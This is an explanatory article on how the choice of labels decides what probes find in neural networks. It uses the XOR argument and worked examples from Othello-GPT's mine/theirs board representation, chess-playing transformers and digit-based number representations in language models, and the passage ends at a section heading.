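# How the choice of concepts decides whether a neural network appears to represent something

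## Activations, probes and labels

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds as it processes an input. The network computes its output in several stages, producing long lists of numbers along the way, called activations, that have no assigned meaning. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, and labels each recording with some fact about the input. The researcher then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training data, the fact is recoverable from the network's activations. Researchers have used probes to look for grammar, the latitude of cities, the truth of statements and signs of deception.

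A researcher has to choose which facts to look for in a network, and that choice can decide the result. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple probe correctly identified the contents of a square 74.5 percent of the time when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", and 98.6 percent of the time when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

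### What a network holds while it runs

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which revises them. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one input position while the network processes a particular input. Activations change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer in which each token is one move of a game, as a test case. The network is small by today's standards, with 8 layers and activations 512 numbers long, so a researcher can inspect eight lists of 512 numbers for each move.

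A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one input position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing activation and leave the old numbers in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as two equations, where h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ and a rescaling step is left out:

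h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The equations imply that the activations after any layer equal the starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because the layers exchange information only through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. When researchers probe a transformer, they usually record the residual stream after a chosen layer.

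A layer takes its input from the residual stream as weighted sums, multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Geometrically, the 512 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction is a vector, or arrow, in that space, and a weighted sum that uses the arrow's components as weights measures how far the point extends along the arrow. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example, from 2013 work on word representations. Subtracting the list of numbers for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man". One arrow seems to mark the step from female to male in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis is, loosely, that networks generally represent features of their input as directions.

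Directions are useful within the network as well as to the researcher. If a fact is encoded along a direction, the next layer can extract it with a single weighted sum.

### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. Their design is still the usual one. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation x for each possible answer. If x has 512 numbers and there are three possible answers, the weights form a matrix W with three rows of 512, and the product Wx is a list of three scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become roughly 79, 11 and 11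 percent. The whole probe is softmax(Wx), sometimes with a constant added to each score.

To train the probe, the researcher repeatedly compares its probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts W to make those labels more probable. The network's own weights don't change. Alain and Bengio point out that this optimisation problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. If a linear probe fails despite ample data, bad luck in training is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

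A non-linear probe has an extra stage. Li and colleagues used softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where W₂ computes a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, and W₁ takes weighted sums of what remains. Without ReLU, the two stages would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The zeroing lets the probe respond to combinations of facts that no single weighted sum can capture. But a more capable probe can also do more of the computing itself, so its success is harder to credit to the network.

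A probe with hundreds or thousands of weights can also memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on examples held out of training. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained the Othello probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* on 3.5 million games, used another 512 to decide when to stop training, and measured accuracy on a further 1,000. Even a held-out score means little without a baseline. In Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" would be right about 53 percent of the time, so a probe that scored 60 percent would have learned very little.

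A network's later layers cannot contain more information about an image than its earlier ones, since they compute everything from what the earlier layers pass on. Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes improved almost without interruption from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error in naming the object in the picture fell from 99 percent at the raw pixels to 31 percent after the last block of layers. The layers had rearranged information already in the pixels so that a weighted sum could recover it. A property is therefore called decodable if some probe can recover it from the activations, and linearly decodable if a linear probe can.

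### Two meanings of "basis"

In any probing experiment, the activations are written in some set of coordinates, and the researcher describes the world in some set of variables. People call both a "basis", which invites confusion because the choice of coordinates and the choice of variables affect a probe very differently.

In linear algebra, a basis is a set of reference arrows that gives coordinates their meaning. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", because rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. But Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that individual coordinates in trained transformers acquire special significance, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting weights during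 training. This matters to anyone who inspects the coordinates one at a time, but it makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, as an example with two numbers shows.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the property of interest is the value of h₁. A linear probe can recover it with the weights (1, 0). If we rewrite every activation in new coordinates, with h₁ + h₂ as the first number and h₂ as the second, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4, 1). The old weights now give 4 instead of 3, but the weights (1, −1) give 4 − 1 = 3. These weights work for every activation because (h₁ + h₂) − h₂ = h₁. Training a probe on the rewritten activations would produce them.

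Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, then replacing the probe's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves every weighted sum unchanged. A linear probe that is free to choose any weights can reach exactly the same score in both sets of coordinates. If researchers penalize large weights, as many do, the match is no longer exact. The same rule applies to the two-layer probe, because its first layer also computes weighted sums and its weights can be adjusted in the same way. The only condition is that A is invertible, since a matrix that collapsed two dimensions into one would destroy information.

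The other kind of "basis" is the labelling, the set of variables and values the researcher uses to describe the world. Alain and Bengio present a probe as a way to ask whether a given part of the model contains any information about a certain factor. The labelling specifies that factor. The researcher fixes the labelling before training starts, and the probe is trained to predict those labels, whatever they are.

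Some changes to the labels don't affect whether a linear probe can predict them. A probe that predicts temperature in Celsius can also predict it in Fahrenheit, because the conversion only multiplies its output by 1.8 and adds 32. Swapping the names of two classes makes no difference either. But the probe may fail when the new labels combine the old variables in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce, which can happen with only two yes-or-no facts.

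### Exclusive or

Take a hallway lamp with a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is lit when exactly one of the switches is up. The lamp's state is the exclusive or, or XOR, of the two switch positions. There are four cases:

| First switch | Second switch | Lamp (XOR of the two) |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | dark |
| down | up | lit |
| up | down | lit |
| up | up | dark |

Suppose a network processes descriptions of this hallway, and its activation consists of two numbers: a, which is 1 when the first switch is up and 0 when it is down, and b, which records the second switch in the same way. A linear probe can read either switch. A linear probe for the lamp would need two weights and a constant such that w₁a + w₂b + c is positive in the two lit cases and negative in the two dark ones. The lit cases require w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The dark cases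 require c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. These two inequalities contradict each other, so no such weights and constant exist.

Drawn on paper, the four cases sit at the corners of a square, with the lit ones at the ends of one diagonal and the dark ones at the ends of the other. If a straight line had both lit corners on one side, the whole diagonal between them would lie on that side, including the centre of the square. The dark diagonal also runs through the centre, so the line cannot have both dark corners on its other side. A line can therefore get at most three corners right. Standard probe training does worse. If the four cases are equally common, the trained probe gives even odds for each of them.

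An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't help, because it turns the square into a parallelogram, whose diagonals also cross. A two-layer probe can compute XOR. Its first stage computes "at least one switch is up" and "the switches are not both up", each of which a straight line can separate, and its second stage checks that both are true. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, notes that of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no variables, only XOR and its opposite cannot be separated by a straight line.

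The lamp is not a more complicated fact than the switches. If a second network's two numbers were the first switch and the lamp, a linear probe would find the lamp but fail on the second switch, because the second switch is up exactly when either the first switch is up or the lamp is lit, but not both. Each of the three facts is the XOR of the other two, so which one is hard for a linear probe depends on which two the network lays out along directions, not on anything in the hallway. A network with a third number could lay out all three, and linear probes would then succeed on each of them.

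With a real network, the researcher doesn't know beforehand which facts have their own direction. In the first network, each switch has one. Someone who thought only of the lamp would find that a linear probe did no better than chance while a two-layer probe scored perfectly, and would naturally conclude that the network stores the hallway in a non-linear form. Li and colleagues reasoned similarly when their linear probes did badly on black and white discs, concluding that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form". Someone who had tried only the linear probe might even conclude that the network held no information about the lamp. Barez and colleagues list that inference, from low accuracy to "not encoded", among the improper uses of probing.

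Researchers base substantial claims on probe scores. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models do sums, treats a linear probe's accuracy at or near 100 percent as the sign that a model has formed a clear and stable representation at that layer. By the same standard, a low score would be evidence against such a representation. But the score depends on both the network and the labels, so a low score alone cannot show whether the network lacks the information or the researcher chose variables that the network does not encode linearly.

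## Othello-GPT: black and white against mine and theirs

Othello is a game for two players, played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. To make a legal move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line can run across, down or diagonally. The player then turns over every trapped disc, sometimes along several lines at once. A player without a legal move has to pass. The game ends when neither player can move, after 60 moves at most, and the player with more discs wins.

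Discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played on it. Colour is harder to follow because a disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move at the far end of a line, and a list of moves shows only where the players put their discs. To find out a disc's current colour, a person would have to replay the game.

### A network trained on lists of moves

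Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on such lists. The network has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. It gets no information about which squares are neighbours, which player made a move or which discs the move turned over. The main version learned only to predict the next move in 20 million games. A program generated these games by picking a random legal move each turn, so the best possible prediction divides the probability equally among the legal moves.

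In games outside the training data, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had an error rate of 5.17 percent. To check that the main version had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent on sequences absent from its training data.

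Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs along several lines, so a network this accurate might encode the board in its activations. It might instead rely on many statistical regularities in the move lists, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a board. Li and colleagues used probes to find out which.

### The evidence for a non-linear board

For each layer they trained 64 probes, one per square, to predict whether the square was black, white or empty after each move. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent at every layer, only slightly better than the 27 to 29 percent of linear probes on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The error rate of the two-layer probes fell from 11.3 percent after the first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh, but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained copy. The untrained copy's activations also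 contain traces of the moves, so its high error rate suggests that the two-layer probes were not simply computing the board from those traces.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether the network's predictions would change. Suppose the square E6 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the network to continue as if it were black. The probe reports "white", and a loss L measures how far this report is from the board the researcher wants. This time the probe's weights stay fixed and the activation x changes instead, in small steps of size α that reduce L:

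x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

The steps continue until the probe classifies the disc as black, and the network then resumes from the altered activation. One edit is usually not enough, because later layers also use activations from before the edit and partly restore the old colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, always at the position of the latest move.

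Li and colleagues checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Across 1,000 test positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, so the network cannot have memorised its continuations. There the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which of them affected a given prediction. In the main version, these were nearly always the squares that made the move legal.

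So the network's output depended on information that a two-layer probe could read but a linear probe could not. This looked like a counterexample to the idea that networks represent features as directions.

### A neuron that fired on alternate moves

Nanda found the clue to a different explanation in a weekend project, which he describes in the March 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, which made the square he numbered C0 illegal for the next player. He then ran the network on both versions and copied the activations of individual neurons, the single units of an MLP, from the first run into the second. Copying the activation of one neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored about 75 percent of the difference in the network's output for C0.

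To see what this neuron responded to, Nanda collected the 1 percent of 3,000 positions in which it was most active. D1 held a black disc and E2 a white one in some of these positions, and the colours were reversed in others. He had also noticed neurons that fired on every other move, on odd-numbered moves in some games and even-numbered moves in others. When he swapped black and white on alternate moves, he found that D1 always belonged to the opponent of the player about to move, and E2 to that player. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, the player can legally move there. This doesn't fully describe the neuron, since it stayed inactive in some positions with the same arrangement. But it gave Nanda the idea that linear probes might be failing because the players take turns.

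Nanda tested this by training one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move, leaving out the first and last five moves of each game. Both probes used the labels "black", "white" and "empty" and were almost perfectly accurate, but their directions were nearly opposite. The probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns when its answers for black and white were swapped. Nanda later learned that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the two-layer probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation.

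Nanda and colleagues tested this systematically on the network that Li and colleagues had trained. They changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. A single linear probe per square could now cover both players' turns. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe labelled correctly.

| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
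|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

With the mine/theirs labels, the simpler linear probe overtook the more powerful one and was well ahead in the earliest layer. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the linear probe's black/white score is below what one could get from knowing who placed each disc, while its mine/theirs score is far above that level, so the difference between the scores doesn't come only from a few easy squares.

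The new directions also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a scaled copy of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. On the same kind of test positions as before, this left an average of 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for gradient editing through the two-layer probe and 2.72 for no edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for gradient editing and 2.73 for no edit. Gradient editing presumably works because it also shifts the activation along the "mine" and "theirs" directions.

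### Why black and white defeated the linear probe

A little algebra shows how a nearly perfect record of the board can be almost useless to a linear probe with the wrong labels. Take a square with a disc on it. Let the colour c be +1 for black and −1 for white. Let the turn t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let the ownership m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then m = c·t, and because t·t is always 1, it is also true that c = m·t. There are four cases:

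| Colour c | Turn t | Ownership m |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (black) | +1 (black to move) | +1 (mine) |
| +1 (black) | −1 (white to move) | −1 (theirs) |
| −1 (white) | +1 (black to move) | −1 (theirs) |
| −1 (white) | −1 (white to move) | +1 (mine) |

This has the same structure as the hallway lamp example, with +1 and −1 in place of up and down. Each column is the product of the other two, which for values of +1 and −1 is equivalent to XOR or its opposite.

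Suppose that the activations hold m along one direction and t along another. The network can easily compute whose turn it is, since black makes the odd-numbered moves as long as nobody passes. A linear probe for colour then has the same problem as the probe for the lamp and can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, a probe that answers "black" when m + t − 1 is positive and "white" when it is negative fails only for a black disc on white's turn.

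Colour also has no correlation with either of the two things the probe can read if the four cases are equally common. In the table, c·m = t and c·t = m. Both products average zero because the turns are balanced and the discs are evenly divided between the players. In real games, however, the player who has just moved has also just captured something, so "theirs" should be somewhat more common than "mine", which gives colour a weak correlation with the turn.

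The linear probe's 75 percent matches "three cases out of four" only by coincidence, because it includes empty squares, which have the same label in both schemes and are easy to recognise. In Li and colleagues' data, 53 percent of squares were empty. A probe that recognised those and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 53 + 23.5 = 76.5 percent of the time. The best black/white linear probes scored 79.6 percent in Li and colleagues' experiment and 75.0 percent in Nanda and colleagues', which is about what one would expect from a probe that can hardly tell the colours apart.

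A two-layer probe can recover the colour with two ReLU units per square:

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

If m and t are both +1, the first unit gives 2, the second gives 0, and the result is +1. If both are −1, the two outputs are swapped and the result is still +1. If m and t differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. So a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, and white otherwise.

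The algebra shows that the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues could do this computation, but not that they did. Nanda speculated that they had learned to extract the turn and the ownership and combine them with an XOR. He considered taking one of the trained probes apart, but decided against it because it looked like too much trouble.

### The choice of positions matters too

The linear probe failed because it used the labels "black" and "white" on both players' turns. On black's turns t is always +1, so c = m, and "black" and "mine" mean the same discs. A linear probe trained only on those positions succeeds with the labels "black" and "white", as Nanda's first experiment showed. On white's turns c = −m, so the same direction works with its sign reversed. A single probe trained on all positions would need opposite weights for the two halves of the data, and these cancel out.

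If black were about to move in 90 percent of the positions, a probe that treated "mine" as "black" would classify about 90 percent of the discs correctly. It would score about the same on a held-out test with the same mixture of turns, even though it would get every disc wrong on white's turns. Li and colleagues could have obtained almost perfect linear probes for black and white by keeping only the half of the positions in which black was about to move. Their result and its reversal therefore depend on the network, the labels and the data together.

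"Mine" and "theirs" have no general advantage either. As with the lamp and the switches, the result would be reversed in a network that held c and t along separate directions. There is a plausible reason why Othello-GPT holds m. The rules treat the players alike, so if every disc on the board changed colour, the legal moves for black would become the legal moves for white. If the network records ownership, one neuron can detect on any turn that D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine", whereas if it recorded colour, it would need one check for black's turns and another for white's.

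This reason is much easier to see in hindsight. The relative labels are awkward for a person following a game, because after each move every disc already on the board changes its label unless the move turned it over. A captured disc was "theirs" for the player who captured it, and it is "theirs" again for the next player, because both the disc's colour and the player to move have changed. A researcher looking for the simplest way to describe the board would naturally choose black and white.

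Nanda and colleagues make a wider point with an imaginary network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could say that the network represents distance non-linearly. But Newton's law uses the square of the distance, so they could equally say that the network represents the relevant quantity linearly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the choice of natural quantity may be "in the eye of the beholder".

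### How the network builds and uses the board

With labels that worked, Nanda and colleagues could trace where the record comes from. Determining whether a square is empty only requires checking which tokens have occurred. A linear probe for this was 76.8 percent accurate before the first layer's attention step and 98.9 percent accurate after it. Each attention step consists of separate units called heads. Some heads draw only on moves by the player about to move, and others only on the opponent's. This fits the relative labels well, because a head that picks out every second move, counting back from the current one, separates the players without any reference to black or white.

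Captures are harder to track. The network has only 8 layers for up to 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time as a program would. Nanda and colleagues found that it also has a linear record of which discs the latest move turned over. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100, rose from 74.8 in the earliest layer to 97.1 in the best. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the average number of errors on the corresponding board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The record therefore affects the network's predictions, although the edit is less precise than a direct change to "mine" or "theirs". *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes part of the mechanism, a neuron discovered by Lin and colleagues that fires after a capturing move and changes the record of the captured discs.

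If the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, it should finish computing the board in an earlier layer than the legal moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes labelled all 64 squares correctly. They compared it with the earliest layer at which the most probable moves, read directly from the residual stream, were all legal. Early in the game, the board usually came first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

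Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has a shortcut for late positions. Few squares are then empty, and most of these are legal moves, so a rough rule based on a square's surroundings may be enough to predict them. Yet edits to the network's board record still worked after move 30, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way to make its predictions, and to use the board record even when it isn't strictly necessary. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether this happens because the shortcut makes the board record less necessary, or whether the network uses the shortcut because it can't compute the board well in late positions.

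### Replications and extensions

All of these results came from one trained network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks, with 1 to 8 layers. In the 8-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for black and white stayed between 74.9 and 75.8 percent at every layer, while the accuracy of those for mine and theirs rose from 90.8 to 99.5 percent. The contrast between the labels therefore also appears in a separately trained network. Hazineh and colleagues also classified the attention heads by the moves they draw on, and found that nearly all of those in the third and fourth layers drew on either the current player's moves or the opponent's.

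Even a one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time or better, and a linear probe could read ownership from it about as well as from the first layer of the 8-layer network. But editing this record of ownership had almost no effect on the one-layer network's predictions. In the 8-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were close to their most accurate. Being able to read the board at a given layer with the right labels therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses it there.

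A network might also hold several linear copies of the board, of which a probe would find only one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a test of this after layer 5, where a probe was 99.4 percent accurate. The researchers removed the components of the activations along the two directions the probe needs for each square, then trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33 percent, no better than a random choice among three labels. That layer therefore seems to hold no second linear copy, although a linear probe cannot rule out a non-linear one.

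Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for linear maps that translate one model's activations into another's, but for this they used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still predicted an illegal move 27 to 38 percent of the time. For the random games, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.97 with the real ones (1 means the same direction), depending on the pair of models and how the map was trained. They take this as strong evidence that the models learn the same board, though the high error rates weaken it. The study also did not compare the two labellings, so it supports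 a shared structure but does not show that the structure is one of mine and theirs.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) extended this work more directly in *MetaOthello*, training networks on ordinary Othello and three variants. In one variant, a capture flips only the two outermost discs of a line. In another, captured discs disappear, and a legal move needs only a neighbouring disc of the player's own colour. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked in every variant, including the one where a square can become empty again. When one network had learned two games, a probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own probe.

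The third variant has the same rules as Othello but a scrambled vocabulary, so that each token stands for a different square. In a network trained on both versions, the probe directions for the two were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation of the space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the best rotation between random directions. Chawla and colleagues also found a single rotation for the activations. When they applied it at almost any layer to a game in the ordinary vocabulary, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled one almost perfectly. The scrambled vocabulary changed the basis in the sense of coordinates but not in the sense of variables, which were ownership in both cases.

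In recent work, Cao and colleagues tested Othello-GPT for more than the state of the board. They fed it sequences with illegal moves and trained linear probes to recognise the violation. The probes could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that capture nothing and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Recognising the last kind depends on whose turn it is as well as on the position of the discs. But a network can still be inconsistent even if probes can read the board from it. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Vafa and colleagues of a version trained on championship games, which accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that had led to the same board.

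Even with the successful labels, there is more than one way to describe what the network represents. A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and treats them as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each label, and a rule for combining them. It reached 99 percent accuracy with just over half as many parameters, and edits based on it left almost no errors. The 192 separate directions could be recalculated from its vectors and rule. Two dimensions were enough to represent the three labels. One separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's.

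## Other cases in which a change of labels changed the finding

Researchers have since reported cases comparable to Othello-GPT's in networks that play chess and in large language models that process numbers, so the reversal is not limited to one small network with an artificial task. In chess, as in Othello, the researchers changed the point of view. With numbers, they first changed the unit of description from whole values to digits, and then changed the form in which a probe had to give its answer. Two teams have also described the same small mathematical networks in quite different terms. Both descriptions turned out to be true, and the dispute was over how much each of them explained.

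### Chess and the player to move

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in written records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks were given no board or rules, but more than 99 percent of their moves were legal. Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 combinations of piece and color. A probe trained on positions from every move classified 86 percent of squares correctly. Probes trained on only one player's moves classified 98.0 to 99.2 percent correctly across the two networks, compared with about 71 percent for probes on a network with random weights.

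Karvonen describes this as a change from white and black to mine and theirs, but in practice he changed which positions he used, as Nanda had done in his first Othello test. The gap between the scores still suggests that the directions for colour depend on whose turn it is, as they would if the network recorded ownership. A more direct test would train one probe with relative labels on both players' moves, as Nanda and colleagues later did for Othello.

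The failure was also milder than in Othello, where the black/white probe scored about 75 percent. One likely reason is that a chess piece's colour is easier to guess from its location. White pawns start on white's side of the board and never move backwards, whereas an Othello disc of either colour can be almost anywhere.

In a follow-up paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen raised the best score to 99.6 percent and tested whether editing the network's record of the board changes its play. He picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the matching direction, such as "my pawn" on C2, from the residual stream, leaving the list of moves in the input unchanged. Without the edit, only about 41 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it still moved the missing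 piece. With the edit, the figure rose to 92.0 percent in the 16-layer network and 90.4 percent in the 8-layer one. The edit also blurred the record of other pawns.

These networks learned from 16 million games between human players. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results with an Othello network trained on human games, which raised the possibility that such records form only in networks trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that there were too few human Othello games, and his chess data was 120 times larger.

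A later chess study, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), rejects the relative labels. It argues that white and black play with very different strategies, and so labels the pieces by colour. But it uses a separate probe for each phase of a move, such as the choice of white's starting square. In four of the five phases the player to move is always the same, so the two labellings are equivalent and the success of the colour labels is not evidence against the relative ones. The edits worked here too. After an edit that removed a piece, the network gave 89 percent of its probability to moves that were legal on the new board, compared with 41 percent without the edit. An edit with a random vector of the same length left the network's preferred choice unchanged in almost 99 percent of cases.

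The study also compared labels for whole pieces with labels for their parts. The direction for "black knight" was close to the sum of the directions that separate probes found for "black" and "knight", so a researcher could start with either set of labels and find much the same thing. The choice between wholes and parts has mattered much more for numbers.

### Numbers and their digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833. A language model that gets this sum wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. A system that stored each number as a quantity, with some noise, would mostly miss by small amounts, so Levy and Geva suspected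 that the model stores digits separately.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B and another language model, Mistral 7B. Their probe computes two weighted sums from an activation, and training pushes these towards the coordinates of a point on a circle. For a digit t in base b, the point is

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

so the ten decimal digits sit 36 degrees apart, like the numbers on a clock with ten hours. To read a number, the researcher takes the nearest point for each digit. To test for the whole value, Levy and Geva used the same kind of probe in base 2000, where every number they tested below 2000 is a single digit.

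Treated as a whole value, the number 375 belongs at 67.5 degrees on a circle with 2,000 points. Its neighbours 374 and 376 are 0.18 degrees away, so the probe has to be accurate to within 0.09 degrees. Treated as three digits, 375 corresponds to 108 degrees for the 3, 252 degrees for the 7 and 180 degrees for the 5, and the probe can be off by up to 18 degrees on each. The whole-value probes identified fewer than 1 percent of the numbers. The digit probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral, averaged over all but the first few layers.

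The digit probes have an advantage because their margin for error is 200 times larger, but probes for digits in other bases have this advantage too. In base 9, for example, 375 is written as 456 (4 × 81 + 5 × 9 + 6), and neighbouring digits are even further apart, at 40 degrees. Levy and Geva tried 15 bases, and accuracy typically did not exceed 20 percent except in base 10 and, to a lesser extent, base 5. So the decimal digits do seem to correspond to something in the network. This is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral, which receives numbers one digit at a time. Llama has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its input does not separate the digits of 375.

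It may seem odd that a linear probe can't recover the value if the digits are there, since the value is itself a weighted sum of them: 100 × 3 + 10 × 7 + 5. The difficulty is that no weighted sum of a point's two coordinates gives the digit. With θ as the digit's angle, the best approximation over all ten digits is

4.5 − cos θ − 3.08 sin θ

This turns 3, 7 and 5 into about 1.9, 7.7 and 5.5, so a linear probe that used only the three circles would output 271 for 375. Its estimates would rise and fall with the true values but would rarely be exact.

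Real activations also seem to encode a number's approximate size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes on Mistral-7B could predict the logarithm of a number, accounting for more than 99.8 percent of its variation, whether the text used ordinary decimals or scientific notation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured how far apart the activations for different numbers are. The logarithm accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in these distances, and the number of digits for 8 to 15 percent. This suggests that a probe for approximate size and a probe for exact digits can both succeed on the same network, though it doesn't directly test Levy and Geva's claim, which is about which digits a number has rather than how many.

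The evidence that the network uses the digits is weaker than the evidence for the board games. Levy and Geva gave Llama sums of the form "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along a digit's two directions. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle and should add 5 to the digit, ignoring any carry. Flipping the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly right 15 percent of the time for the hundreds digit, 10 percent for the tens and 15 percent for the units. About half of the outputs were at least close to the intended number. An edit based on a linear record of the whole value was exactly right less than 1 percent of the time, so the digit directions clearly matter, but Levy and Geva allow that the model may also hold other records of the number. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds a different kind of causal evidence by identifying groups of components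 that each handle one digit position in simple sums.

### Whole values after all

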